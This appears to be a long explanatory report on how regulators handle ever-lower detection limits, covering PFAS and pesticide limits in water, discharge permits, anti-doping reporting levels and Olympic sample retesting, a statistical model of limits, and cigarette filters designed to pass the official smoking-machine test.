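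A second proposal, announced the same day, would abolish the limits that are based on an estimate of harm. These are the limits for PFHxS, PFNA and HFPO-DA, and a limit on mixtures of these three chemicals and a fourth. If EPA adopts the proposal, the only remaining federal limits on PFAS in drinking water will be the two that depend on what laboratories could measure from 2017 to 2019.

This proposal rests on a procedural error, again not on measurement. Industry groups and water suppliers had already challenged the 2024 rule in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. According to *PFAS in Drinking Water*, a timeline kept by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, EPA told the court in September 2025 that it had issued the limits it now wants to remove without following the required public comment procedures, and asked the court to strike them down. The court refused in January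 2026 because the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action". In March it also refused to put that part of the case on hold, and it heard oral argument on 18 September.

Public comment on both proposals closed on 20 July 2026, according to EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026). Jones reported in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (2026) that neither proposal was final on 21 November, so the 2024 requirements still applied.

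### Europe's limit for pesticides

In 1980 the European Community's first drinking-water directive, 80/778/EEC, limited any single pesticide to 0.1 µg/L and all pesticides together to 0.5 µg/L. The legislators wanted no pesticides in drinking water, so they set the limit for a single pesticide close to the smallest amount that laboratories could then detect. The EU kept both limits when it replaced the directive in 1998 and again in 2020.

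Laboratories can now measure well below 0.1 µg/L. The 2020 directive requires them to use methods with a quantitation limit no higher than 30 percent of the legal limit. For most pesticides, that means 0.03 µg/L, and many laboratories can measure much less. A rule of "none detectable" would have become stricter as methods improved, but under the fixed limit, water with 0.05 µg/L of a weedkiller still complies, as it would have in 1980.

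The usual objection to the European limit is that it has no connection with harm. According to EPA's review, the US limit for glyphosate, a common weedkiller, equals the health goal of 700 µg/L, which is 7,000 times the European limit. The US limit for atrazine, another weedkiller, is 3 µg/L, or 30 times the European limit. A European supplier may have to install carbon filters, at its customers' expense, to remove glyphosate at levels far below what American regulators consider harmless.

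A uniform limit can also be too high for some substances. In 1998 the EU set a lower limit of 0.03 µg/L for the persistent insecticides aldrin, dieldrin, heptachlor and heptachlor epoxide. People who supported the original aim can also object that 0.1 µg/L no longer means "none", because it now permits detectable amounts of pesticide.

There are still good reasons to keep the limit. It covers a new pesticide from the first day of sale, before toxicologists have agreed on a safe dose. It also leaves a margin for mixtures and for effects nobody has studied yet. EU rules for approving pesticides use 0.1 µg/L as a ceiling for groundwater, so manufacturers know what standard a product must meet before they develop it. Water suppliers also benefit from a stable limit.

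These reasons support a stable limit, but they don't show that 0.1 is the right one. A limit of 0.3 would have been just as stable and cheaper to meet. There is a stronger case against lowering the 0.1 limit just because instruments have improved. For most pesticides, it is already far below the level at which toxicologists expect harm, so a lower limit would add cost without a known benefit. If a particular pesticide is dangerous below 0.1, the EU can set a separate limit for it, as it did in 1998.

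### When the limit is lower than any test can measure

EPA avoids setting a drinking-water limit below what laboratories can measure, but its waste-water rules allow such limits. A factory or sewage works needs a permit to discharge into a river, and the permit writer may have to calculate a limit from how much of a pollutant the river can hold without harm to fish or to people who eat them. That calculation doesn't depend on laboratory methods, so the limit can be too low for any approved test to measure.

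The permit holder must normally use a test from EPA's approved list, which often includes several for the same pollutant. For mercury, an older test, Method 245.1, measures down to about 200 parts per trillion, while Method 1631E measures down to 0.5. Suppose a permit allows 12 parts per trillion. A factory that discharged 150 and used the older test could report no measurable mercury, despite exceeding its limit more than twelve times over.

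In August 2014, EPA issued a rule requiring "sufficiently sensitive" methods. For monitoring under a permit, an approved method qualifies if its *minimum level* (roughly its quantitation limit) is at or below the permit limit. If no approved method qualifies, the permit holder must use the one with the lowest minimum level. Similar requirements apply to test results in permit applications.

With a limit of 12, the factory may use Method 1631E or a cheaper approved method that measures down to 5, because either can show whether it complies. With a limit of 0.3, it must use Method 1631E, and a discharge of 0.4 would be a breach that the test could not reliably show. Under EPA's 1991 guidance, permit writers should put the calculated limit in the permit anyway and treat the minimum level as the point at which the authorities can establish a breach.

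Better tests therefore affect discharge permits more directly than drinking water limits. If EPA approved a mercury test with a minimum level of 0.2, the factory with the limit of 0.3 would have to use it, and its discharge of 0.4 would become a provable breach. The limit would stay at 0.3, so the factory could not be penalized for discharging less than that, however sensitive tests became. A water supplier has no such assurance about the PFOA limit, because the health goal is zero and a future limit could be anywhere between zero and 4.0.

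The EU deals with the problem by regulating laboratories. Commission Directive 2009/90/EC applies to the monitoring of rivers, lakes, coastal waters and groundwater. It requires a method's quantitation limit to be no more than 30 percent of the environmental standard, and its measurement uncertainty to be no more than 50 percent at the level of the standard. For a standard of 4.0 parts per trillion, a laboratory would have to be able to measure levels as low as 1.2. It could then reliably measure each of the 3.9s in the drinking-water example, and the average of 4.2 would count as a breach. If laboratories could measure no lower than 4.0, the lowest standard they could check under the 30 percent rule would be about 13.

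Many European standards are based on toxicology and are much lower than that. In 2013 the EU set the standard for PFOS in rivers and lakes at an annual average of 0.65 parts per trillion. Thirty percent of that is about 0.2 parts per trillion, a twentieth of the practical quantitation level that EPA later used for drinking water. Where no method meets the criteria, the directive applies a best-method rule with a limit on expense, requiring the best available technique "not entailing excessive costs".

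The directive also handles low results differently from the American drinking-water rule. A laboratory enters half its quantitation limit for any result below it. If the method meets the 30 percent requirement, each such result adds at most 15 percent of the standard, so clean water cannot fail. A poor method, however, could make clean water appear to exceed the standard. If a laboratory with a quantitation limit of 2.0 found no PFOS all year, its calculated average would be 1.0, above the standard of 0.65. To prevent this, the directive has the laboratory report any average below its quantitation limit as "less than" that limit. Under a 2013 amendment to the law on water standards, the authorities leave the substance out when they judge the water's overall chemical status if the quantitation limit of the best affordable technique is above the standard.

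Leaving a substance out of the assessment is fair to a country that cannot measure such low concentrations, but it also means a river can be classed as good because nobody could check for the substance. A neighbouring country with better laboratories might find PFOS at 0.9 in the same river and have to class it as failing.

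## How does anti-doping law deal with ever smaller traces?

European authorities leave a pollutant out of a river's assessment if no affordable test can measure it at the level of the standard. Anti-doping officials instead store urine samples and retest them when a better method arrives. For most banned drugs they apply a best-method rule, which has exposed many dopers whom earlier tests missed but has also caught athletes who swallowed a trace by accident.

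### Any identified quantity

Under WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code*, whose new edition takes effect on 1 January 2027, "any reported quantity" of a banned substance in an athlete's sample is a violation, with some exceptions. The same applies to a metabolite, a substance that the body makes from the drug. The Code makes it each athlete's "personal duty" to keep banned substances out of their body, so officials don't have to show that the athlete took the drug on purpose or was careless, and fault affects only the punishment.

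The smallest trace that counts against an athlete depends on the laboratory. Every laboratory must be able to detect a drug at WADA's *minimum required performance level*, but a smaller amount can still count. Under WADA's laboratory standard, individual laboratories "may and are expected to achieve better performance".

Each laboratory also determines its own limit of identification, the concentration at which it identifies the substance in 95 percent of samples. It may report a finding below that limit if the sample meets WADA's identification criteria. Suppose the limit is 0.5 nanograms per millilitre (ng/ml), and the laboratory identifies the substance in only a third of samples at 0.2 ng/ml. An identification at 0.2 ng/ml that meets the criteria is still good evidence that the substance is there. But two athletes with 0.2 ng/ml in their urine can get different results by luck, or because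 their samples went to different laboratories.

### What retesting has found

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has stored the samples from every Summer Games since 2004. A stored urine sample can be tested again when methods improve, as can a saved copy of a released AI model. The largest retesting programme for a single Games covered London 2012. The International Testing Agency (ITA), which has run the IOC's anti-doping work since 2018, reports the results in *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012*. Laboratories retested 2,727 samples, chosen by sport, country or information from investigations. They found 73 violations, 64 of them in weightlifting and athletics, and the IOC withdrew 31 medals.

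Most of these cases came from a test that did not exist in 2012. It detects long-term metabolites of anabolic steroids, which remain detectable well after the markers used in earlier tests have gone. An athlete could have stopped taking a steroid early enough to pass the tests in London and still have had these metabolites in the stored urine. As with nitrofurans in pigs, much of the improvement came from testing for a different marker.

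The paper *Institutional initiatives of the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping policies* compares what laboratories found during recent Summer Games with what they found later.

| Games | Samples taken | Positive at the time | Positive on retest | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 4,800 | 6 | 54 | Finished |
| London 2012 | 5,000 | 7 | 73 | Finished |
| Rio 2016 | 4,882 | 6 | 10 | Due to end in September 2026 |
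| Tokyo 2020 | 6,184 | 11 | No figures yet | Until 2031 |
| Paris 2024 | 6,130 | 5 | No figures yet | Until 2034 |

Retesting the London samples found about ten times as many cases as the original tests. The 73 violations were 2.7 percent of the retested samples, but because ITA picked the riskier samples, the rate among the others was probably lower.

The effect on medals has been large. In *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations That Have Impacted Medal Results*, Kolliari-Turner, Oliveira Lima and colleagues (2021) counted 134 medals affected by doping violations at the Summer Games from 1968 to 2012. Officials identified 26 percent of the violations at the time and 74 percent in retrospect: 57 percent came from IOC retests and 17 percent from violations at events before the Games. Violations found by retesting became public an average of 6.8 years after the Games.

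The retests covered only the Games of 2004, 2008 and 2012 because the IOC had not kept samples from earlier ones, so nobody can tell how many medals from the previous nine Games a better test would have changed. The findings depend heavily on progress in detecting a few drugs, since two steroids, dehydrochloromethyltestosterone and stanozolol, made up 79 percent of the substances detected. Weightlifting was among the worst affected sports. According to *Doping practices in international weightlifting*, 515 lifters competed in Beijing and London, and retests caught 61 of them, including 34 medallists.

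Rio has produced far fewer cases. ITA (2026) reported in January that the programme was nearly complete, with ten positive findings, most of them due to new methods and greater sensitivity. AP's *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests* reports that one of the athletes had won a bronze medal in weightlifting. Dopinglist's *Re-analysis program for the Olympic Games Rio 2016 is launched*, which draws on an ITA press release, notes that the laboratory in Rio already had the steroid test behind most of the London cases, which left less for a retest to find. But the first round of tests in Rio had found only six cases even with that method, so dopers had probably changed drugs, stopped earlier or failed a test before the Games.

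### The ten-year window

The limitation period for bringing a case was eight years for the London samples and is ten years for samples taken since 2015. The ITA planned its retests of the Rio samples around the ten-year limit (ITA, 2023). It started with samples from athletes who were still competing, so that it could finish those before the Paris Games, and scheduled the rest for 2025.

A case can take up most of the window. Soslan Daurov, a Belarusian wrestler, gave a sample in Rio on 12 August 2016. ITA reported in October that the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) had found him guilty of a violation on 18 September 2026 and disqualified his 15th-place result. ITA is now storing all the samples from the 2026 Winter Games in Milan and Cortina for up to ten years.

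Storing samples for retesting is meant to make athletes fear tests that nobody has invented yet. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior*, a simulation study, draws on the theory that punishment deters people more if it is certain, severe and quick. Retesting makes punishment more certain, but the punishment comes late. A lifter who expects to retire before the retest may care little about losing a medal seven years later.

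### Traces from medicines, meat and unknown sources

A laboratory that can detect the last traces of a steroid can also detect traces of another drug in a headache pill. *Generic Pharmaceuticals as a Source of Diuretic Contamination in Athletes* (Eichner, Lewis et al., 2021) describes nine athletes who tested positive for diuretics, in cases the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) handled between 2017 and 2020. Diuretics make the body lose water. WADA bans them because they can hide other drugs, and athletes in sports with weight classes may take them to get under a limit.

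In each case USADA attributed the result to a permitted generic medicine contaminated with a diuretic. All nine athletes had less than 5 ng/ml of diuretic in their urine, and most had less than 1. A swimmer with 0.5 ng/ml of hydrochlorothiazide had been taking an antibiotic whose capsule shells each contained 30 nanograms of the drug. An archer had been taking thyroid tablets, and the three that the laboratory tested contained between 26 and 680 nanograms of diuretic. A normal dose of a diuretic is tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of times larger than these amounts. The contamination was within the FDA's limits for manufacturers, which are based mainly on safety.

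USADA found none of the athletes at fault, but they had declared their medicines and still had some left, and USADA could pay for the laboratory work. Eichner and colleagues, most of whom worked for USADA, doubt that every anti-doping organisation could do the same.

Even in these cases the amounts don't always match. One Paralympic athlete had an estimated 0.9 ng/ml of torasemide in the urine, and the tablets that USADA blamed contained 0.4 nanograms each. At that concentration, a 90-millilitre sample, the smallest that WADA considers suitable, would contain 81 nanograms, about as much as 200 of the tablets. The tablets the athlete had already taken may have been much more contaminated, since the archer's varied 26-fold. Still, the match is weak for a case in which investigators had the medicine.

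*The regulation of threshold levels for prohibited substances* (Duffy, Henderson and O'Brien, 2023) describes the case of the Australian swimmer Shayna Jack. In June 2019 she gave a sample at a training camp, and the laboratory found ligandrol, an unapproved drug that bodybuilders take to gain muscle. An expert called the amount "pharmacologically irrelevant", and Jack never found out how the drug entered her body. The default ban for ligandrol is four years. Athletes who did not take it intentionally get two years, but to get less they must show how the drug probably entered their body.

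Jack spent a lot of time and money looking for the source of the ligandrol. She paid $6,000 for a hair test, which showed no long-term use but could not exclude a single dose. She told CAS that she still didn't know where the drug had come from. The court accepted that she had not doped intentionally. She served a two-year ban and missed the Tokyo Olympics.

Brenton Rickard swam in the heats for the Australian relay team that won bronze at the 2012 London Olympics, and he retired in 2013. In September 2020 he learned that a retest of his London sample had found 6 ng/ml of furosemide, a diuretic. In 2012, WADA required laboratories to detect diuretics at 250 ng/ml, about forty times that concentration. Rickard blamed over-the-counter medicines he had taken before racing, but after eight years he had little chance of proving it.

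The IOC took Rickard to CAS, and under swimming's rules the whole relay team could have lost its medal. In August 2021 the IOC dropped the case because WADA was introducing a reporting level of 20 ng/ml for furosemide and five other diuretics. By then Rickard had spent about $50,000 on lawyers, which he couldn't recover because CAS had never ruled.

The IOC had been more lenient with some athletes who had competed in Beijing. Retests found that a few samples contained low levels of clenbuterol, a banned drug that can come from contaminated meat. The IOC brought no cases, reasoning that athletes could not fairly be expected to prove what they had eaten eight years earlier. The same argument applied to Rickard's tablets.

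Contaminated meat is still a problem for athletes. In September 2026, the Colombian cyclist German Gomez Becerra established that meat he had eaten in Colombia caused his positive test for boldenone, a steroid developed for animals. According to ITA's *Cyclist German Gomez Becerra receives a finding of No Fault or negligence*, he received no ban, but he had committed a violation, and the rules required ITA to publish it.

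Some sources would be nearly impossible to trace. In an experiment for a German documentary in 2021, researchers touched 12 men with a small dose of a steroid. All 12 later tested positive, and one still did after 15 days. Duffy and colleagues take this as a warning about accidental contact. But the experiment was about sabotage, and the researchers had mixed the steroid with a substance that helps it through the skin, so it doesn't show that an athlete can test positive after shaking hands with someone who happens to use steroids.

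### Decision limits and reporting levels

WADA has two ways of excusing small amounts. The older one is for drugs that athletes may take up to a certain amount, such as the asthma medicine salbutamol. WADA sets a threshold for the concentration in urine, and laboratories have to measure the drug precisely. Because no measurement is exact, WADA adds a margin called a guard band:

decision limit = threshold + guard band

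The laboratory reports a violation only when the measured concentration is above the decision limit. WADA sets the guard band so that the laboratory can then be at least 95 percent confident that the true concentration is over the threshold.

For carboxy-THC, which the body makes from cannabis, the threshold has been 150 ng/ml since 2013. Suppose measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 ng/ml. The guard band is then 1.645 × 15, or about 25 ng/ml, and the decision limit is 175 ng/ml. An athlete whose urine really contains 160 ng/ml is over the threshold but will pass about five times out of six. WADA accepts this to avoid punishing athletes who are under the threshold.

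The *minimum reporting level*, or *reporting level*, applies to drugs that have no permitted dose but sometimes get into athletes by accident. The laboratory compares the athlete's sample with a calibration sample that contains 120 percent of the reporting level, and reports the athlete only if the athlete's sample gives the stronger signal. It doesn't need an exact measurement to do this. For furosemide, the reporting level is 20 ng/ml and the calibration sample contains 24 ng/ml, so in practice the laboratory reports only athletes whose samples contain more than about 24 ng/ml.

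WADA introduced reporting levels gradually. Its 2004 rules allowed laboratories to report amounts below the performance level. In 2009 it recommended that they stop reporting a drug banned only during competition if the amount was less than 10 percent of that level, and in 2013 it raised the figure to 50 percent. Athletes may lawfully take such drugs between competitions, and a trace can remain on the day of a race. For these drugs, a requirement for laboratories had partly become a limit for athletes, much as the EU's performance limits became limits for food.

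In 2022 WADA replaced the percentages with a list of reporting levels for individual substances. Some of these levels had already appeared in technical letters in 2021. According to Sports Integrity Initiative (2021), the letters followed the advice of a WADA working group on contaminants. By 2022 more than 30 substances had a reporting level, while only eight had a decision limit in WADA's main document on those limits.

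WADA's limit of 20 ng/ml for diuretics shows that it can set a threshold without reference to the best instrument. The limit has to be high enough to excuse athletes who took contaminated tablets and low enough to catch those using a diuretic to hide another drug. WADA concluded that a diuretic at 20 ng/ml or less would not mask anything. Eichner and colleagues compared nine contamination cases with samples from athletes who had a prescription or had committed a violation, and found that any limit from 5 to 100 ng/ml would separate contamination from ordinary doses. The highest concentration in the nine cases was 4 ng/ml, and WADA's limit is five times that.

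WADA keeps setting reporting levels for more substances. WADA (2025) announced one for clomifene, a banned fertility drug, from 1 January 2026, because farmers may give it to hens to make them lay more eggs. The level applies to clomifene itself, not its metabolites. Boldenone had a reporting level by 2022, but Gomez Becerra was still found to have committed a boldenone violation.

### Should WADA assess every banned substance?

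Duffy and colleagues think WADA has added these limits too haphazardly. It seldom explains changes to the decision limits, and it sets a decision limit for salbutamol but a reporting level for salmeterol, a similar asthma drug. Athletes can't contest any of this, because the 2021 Code bars challenges to WADA's decisions on whether to set a reporting level and where to set it. Duffy and colleagues propose that WADA check whether every substance on the banned list needs a limit, and update the limits at least once a year. WADA does not seem to be revising its document on decision limits yearly, since German Sport University Cologne's *Decision limits for doping substances* gives the 2022 document as the one for January 2026.

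They don't argue that every substance should have a limit. WADA would have to find out how easily each drug spreads, how common it is in food and medicines, and what concentrations accidental exposure can produce. They admit this would be slow and expensive. In the meantime, they want officials to hold back a case if the drug may soon get a limit. That would have spared Rickard most of his legal costs.

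The main objection to limits is that they could help athletes who micro-dose, which means taking small, frequent doses to avoid detection. If the reporting level were published, these athletes could aim to stay below it. Duffy and colleagues answer that laboratories could report amounts below the level as "atypical findings". These are not violations, but they lead to an investigation, and the athlete could expect more tests. The finding would stay on record and count against the athlete if they later tested positive.

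This would help against an athlete who keeps doping, but it is less useful against one who took a large dose weeks ago and then stopped, because further tests will find nothing. The London retests worked because laboratories could identify the remains of a steroid long after the athlete had taken it. With a reporting level high enough to clear everyone exposed by accident, some of those weightlifters might not have been caught.

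Diuretics are an easier case because a diuretic hides other drugs only while there is enough of it in the urine, so a trace is no use to a doper. A trace can still matter in sports with weight classes, because it may be left over from a full dose that the athlete took to make the weight before recovering. WADA's rule for diuretics provides for extra investigation in those sports, according to Eichner and colleagues.

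Ligandrol is a harder case because one of its metabolites is detectable for up to 21 days, so the amount in Jack's sample could have come from accidental exposure or from the end of a deliberate course. A reporting level would have cleared her, but it would also clear a doper with the same amount. WADA would need to know which explanation is more common at that concentration, and nobody seems to have measured that. This is a good reason to study each substance, as Duffy and colleagues propose, but it may be right to have no reporting level for some drugs.

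### Lowered limits and better tests

Under WADA's new laboratory standard, in force from 1 January 2027, a lowered decision limit or reporting level does not apply to samples collected before its effective date, even if the laboratory has already adopted it. If such a sample exceeds only the new limit, the laboratory reports it as negative and records the details in a comment. If WADA raises a limit or makes the identification criteria stricter, laboratories must apply the change as soon as WADA has approved and published it, even before its effective date.

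The applicable limit is the one in force when the sample is collected, not when the athlete took the drug. An athlete who takes a permitted amount in December can therefore exceed a lower limit that takes effect in January, if they are tested then and the drug is still in their body. WADA publishes changes in advance, so a careful athlete has some warning.

Similarly, the 2027 edition of the Code is not retroactive, except where a milder rule would help the athlete and for a few provisions, including the limitation period. However, if a laboratory broke a procedural requirement that WADA has since abolished, the athlete cannot use the breach as a defence.

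Retesting seems to conflict with this, because it lets officials punish an athlete for a sample that passed its first test. The table shows how the two rules work together for hypothetical samples collected in 2027.

| Sample from 2027 | What happens later | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 ng/ml, reporting level 20 | WADA lowers the level to 10 in 2029 | Still negative |
| 15 ng/ml, reporting level 10, not yet analysed | WADA publishes a level of 20 | Negative |
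| 0.05 ng/ml, no reporting level, not detected in 2027 | A better test identifies the drug in 2032 | Violation |
| 0.05 ng/ml, no reporting level, not detected in 2027 | WADA introduces a level of 0.1 before the retest in 2032 | Negative |

The two differ because a lower limit changes what athletes may have in their bodies, while a better test only changes what officials can prove. An athlete who used an asthma inhaler within the old limit obeyed the rules, and punishing that athlete under a new limit would be unfair. A weightlifter who took stanozolol before London broke the rules of 2012, whether or not anyone could detect it, and sport has no reason to protect that weightlifter's reliance on a weak test. ITA tested the London samples for substances that were banned in 2012, and it noted that the steroids in the Rio samples were already on the 2016 list.

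The distinction is less convincing for an athlete who swallowed a trace by accident. If a drug has no reporting level, the smallest amount that leads to a violation is whatever the laboratory can identify, which shrinks as instruments improve. Under the Code, Rickard had broken the rules in 2012. In practice, a sample with 6 ng/ml of furosemide would not have led to a violation in 2012 but could in 2020. He had not relied on the weaker test, since he didn't know there was anything to find. The delay also deprived him of evidence, because with a prompt result he could have sent the tablets to a laboratory, as the USADA athletes did.

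A reporting level solves this problem for the drugs that have one, because it also applies to old samples and doesn't change when instruments improve. Ligandrol had no such level when Duffy and colleagues wrote in 2023. According to ITA's *Olympic Games Rio 2016 re-analysis*, a retest has since found a ligandrol metabolite in a sample that a track cyclist gave on 16 August 2016. To avoid a ban altogether, an athlete in that position has to show how the drug got into his body a decade ago.

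## What does each kind of rule gain and lose?

Under best-method rules, exporters have lost whole cargoes over traces that may have harmed nobody. A fixed-method rule helped keep carbadox on sale for years after chemists had found a carcinogen in treated pigs. Other things were also changing, including how often inspectors checked and which drugs farmers used, so these cases alone don't show how much of the trouble the rules caused. A model can show the effect of the rule separately by keeping the food the same while the test improves.

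### The same food under five limits

Suppose the concentrations of a contaminant in food follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most samples then contain very little and a few contain a lot. Let the median be 0.01 µg/kg and the standard deviation of the natural logarithms 1.5, so that about two-thirds of samples contain between 0.002 and 0.045 µg/kg. The share of samples above a limit *L* is

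share above *L* = 1 − Φ(ln(*L* / 0.01) / 1.5)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For a limit of 0.3, the expression in brackets is 3.40 / 1.5 = 2.27, and 1.2 percent of a bell curve lies above that.

The table gives the results for 1,000 samples. The last two columns are based on the assumption that the food becomes harmful at 0.03 µg/kg, which makes 232 of the samples harmful.

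| Limit (µg/kg) | Samples rejected | Harmful samples passed | Harmless samples rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12 | 220 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 36 | 196 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 232 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 0 | 268 |
| 0.003 | 789 | 0 | 557 |

The values 0.3 and 0.15 are the EU's old and new limits for chloramphenicol. In the model, halving the limit triples the number of violations, and using an instrument ten times as sensitive multiplies it by twenty, though the food is no more contaminated. Anyone who saw only the number of rejected cargoes would think contamination had risen sharply.

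How much violations increase depends on how widely contamination varies. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 1.5, halving the limit from 0.3 to 0.15 would raise violations from about 3 in 10,000 samples to 34.

A frozen test that is too weak does badly in the same model. Inspectors miss 95 percent of the harmful samples with the limit at 0.3, and still miss 85 percent with it at 0.15.

### When does a better test help?

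Call the concentration at which the authorities would act if they could measure perfectly the *level of concern*, *H*. In the table it is 0.03. If the smallest amount that counts under the rule is above *H*, every misjudged sample is harmful food that passes. If it is below *H*, every misjudged sample is harmless food that inspectors reject. Either way,

misjudged share = share of samples between *L* and *H*

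This share shrinks to zero as the test's limit, *L*, falls to the level of concern, *H*, and grows again as *L* falls further. A better test therefore improves a best-method rule only while *L* is above *H*.

A limit of 0.01 leads to more misjudged samples (268) than a limit of 0.3 (220), but those totals give both kinds of error equal weight. If passing a harmful sample does more than 1.2 times as much damage as rejecting a harmless one, the limit of 0.01 is still better. For a limit of 0.003, the break-even ratio is 2.5.

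Toxicologists rarely know the level of concern exactly, and defenders of best-method rules can fairly say that a low limit guards against their mistakes. The model shows how much lower the limit should be. Let *p* be the chance that harm begins below the limit, and let passing a harmful sample be *k* times as bad as rejecting a harmless one. Raising the limit slightly lets a few more samples through. If harm begins below the limit, each of them does *k* units of damage, and if it doesn't, each saves one unit. Gains and losses balance when

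*k* × *p* = 1 − *p*, or *p* = 1 / (*k* + 1)

If *k* is 19, the limit should be set at the level where there is a 5 percent chance that harm begins below it. If the best estimate of *H* is 0.03 µg/kg and the uncertainty around it is lognormal with a standard deviation of 1, the limit should be about 0.006 µg/kg. Uncertainty is a good reason for a stricter limit, but the limit is still a particular number that changes with new toxicological evidence, not with better laboratory equipment.

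Some carcinogens may have no safe dose, so there is no *H* to find. If risk is proportional to dose, the benefit of a limit depends on how much of the contaminant inspectors remove. With samples of equal size, rejecting everything above 0.3 µg/kg removes 22 percent of the contaminant and destroys 1.2 percent of the food. Rejecting everything above 0.03 µg/kg removes 78 percent of the contaminant and destroys 23 percent of the food. Lowering the limit from 0.01 to 0.003 µg/kg removes another 6 percent of the contaminant but destroys another 29 percent of the food. Without a safe dose, regulators have to choose a level of concern, as FDA does with its one-in-a-million cancer risk.

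Where authorities can specify a level of concern and laboratories can measure it, a numerical limit set at that level, with any valid test allowed, works better than requiring either a fixed test or the most sensitive one. The choice between fixed-method and best-method rules matters most where laboratories cannot yet measure the level of concern, or where there is no agreement on what it is. This distinction does not help in choosing a rule for quantities that are defined by the method used to measure them.

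### Notice and planning

A producer can plan around a limit only if it knows in advance what the limit requires. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) built an economic theory of legal drafting on when a law gets its content. In Kaplow's terms, lawmakers give a *rule* its content before people act, while a court or official gives a *standard* its content afterwards, when applying it. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow stresses that this distinction is separate from how detailed the law is.

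By this definition, a ban on any residue that a valid test can find is a standard, although it looks like a very strict rule. A shrimp farmer who harvests in March can't know which instrument a laboratory will use in June. Under a fixed-method rule, the farmer knows the test method before the harvest.

Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to settle their content in advance, and standards cost more each time someone has to apply them. A rule is therefore the cheaper choice if

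extra cost of writing it < number of cases × extra cost per case under a standard

Suppose a fixed limit costs €2 million in studies and consultation to set, while a rule that follows the best available method costs €5,000 per consignment in disputes over whether the newest test was valid. The fixed limit pays for itself after 400 consignments. A port that handles 1,000 a year would recover the cost in about five months, but an agency that licenses one large plant every few years never would. Only cases that arise before the limit needs rewriting count towards recovering the cost, so fast progress in testing weakens the argument for a fixed limit.

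Workers' compensation in Pennsylvania shows how tying a threshold to the newest way of measuring affects planning. Under a 1996 law, a doctor rated an injured worker's impairment as a percentage of the whole body. Workers rated at 50 percent or more kept total disability benefits, while those below 50 percent moved to partial disability benefits, which the law capped at 500 weeks. Doctors had to use the "most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association (AMA). Bremer (2013), in *Incorporation by Reference*, calls this a *dynamic reference*, which adopts the latest version of a document, as opposed to a *static reference*, which names a particular version.

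The guide was in its fourth edition when the law passed and in its sixth when a doctor examined Mary Ann Protz, who had injured her knee working for a school district. The doctor rated her impairment at 10 percent. Pellegrini (2015), writing for a state appeals court in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board*, noted that each edition "can change the impairment rating for the same injury".

According to the opinion, when the sixth edition came out in January 2008, state officials also let doctors use either the fifth or the sixth until the end of August, to give them time to take a training course. The same court later ruled that officials had no power to grant this grace period, because the law required the most recent edition. A dynamic reference without a delay thus meant that doctors had to use a method they had not yet learned. The EU avoided this problem by giving laboratories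 three years to prepare for its lower limits on banned drugs.

A fixed method gives good notice only if people can read it. Many such methods are in copyrighted documents that private bodies sell. Bremer found that one American toy safety standard cost $71, the international one about $210 and the European one about $379. In 2012 Congress barred the US pipeline safety agency from relying on documents that the public couldn't read free online. An official's assistant had reportedly asked a standards body for a pipeline standard and was told it would cost more than $1,000.

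### Comparing years and laboratories

Suppose farmers in the model clean up their practices and the median concentration halves to 0.005 µg/kg, while the laboratories' limit falls from 0.3 to 0.03. Under a best-method rule, the share of samples that inspectors reject rises from 1.2 to 12 percent, so contamination appears ten times worse in the official figures even though it has halved. Under a limit fixed at 0.3, the share rejected falls from 1.2 to 0.3 percent.

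Regulators can get most of this benefit without fixing the method in law. If laboratories record the measured concentration as well as whether the sample passed, anyone can later count how many samples would have exceeded the old limit. This works for substances such as lead or chloramphenicol. For quantities defined by the test method, such as oxygen demand, some laboratory has to keep running the old test alongside the new one, at least long enough to see how the results differ.

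Differences between laboratories are harder to correct afterwards, because the cargo has gone by then. A common limit stops traders from seeking out the least sensitive laboratory, but ordinary laboratories must be able to meet it, so food may pass even when the best laboratory finds that it is contaminated.

### What people do when they know the test

A producer who knows exactly how inspectors will test a product can design the product for the test. EU law limits a cigarette to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide. It also names the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) methods for measuring them, in which a machine smokes the cigarette. *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?*, from the Dutch anti-tobacco campaign site TabakNee, explains that filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. The machine leaves these holes open,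 while a smoker's fingers and lips may cover some of them.

The Dutch public health institute RIVM repeated the test in 2018 with the filter holes covered. DutchNews.nl (2022) reports tar at up to 26 times "the official norm". That probably means 26 times the result of the official test, since 26 times the legal limit would be 260 mg, more than a third of the weight of the tobacco in a typical cigarette. Either way, a manufacturer could make holes in the filter that lowered the official reading much more than they lowered what smokers inhaled.

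In 2018, a Dutch foundation for preventing youth smoking asked the authorities to enforce the limits against such cigarettes, and they refused. According to *Filter cigarettes* (2022), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the court held that the ISO method was valid and bound manufacturers but not the general public, because the EU had never published it in its official journal. DutchNews.nl's *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022) reports that judges in Rotterdam then found "strong indications" that filter cigarettes broke the limits and gave the Dutch regulator six weeks to start enforcing them properly. The case returned to the Court of Justice, whose ruling, which Eunews (2026) calls "more balanced", confirmed the foundation's right to monitor compliance.

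TabakNee's *EC ordered to tackle rigged cigarette at EU Court hearing* reports the industry's defence that the limits and the method belong together, and that no machine can fully imitate a smoker. Both points are correct. The amount of tar a smoking machine measures depends on the method, so a limit of 10 mg by one method is a different limit by another. But this is a reason to set a new limit along with a new test, not to keep a test that manufacturers have learned to pass by putting holes in the filter.

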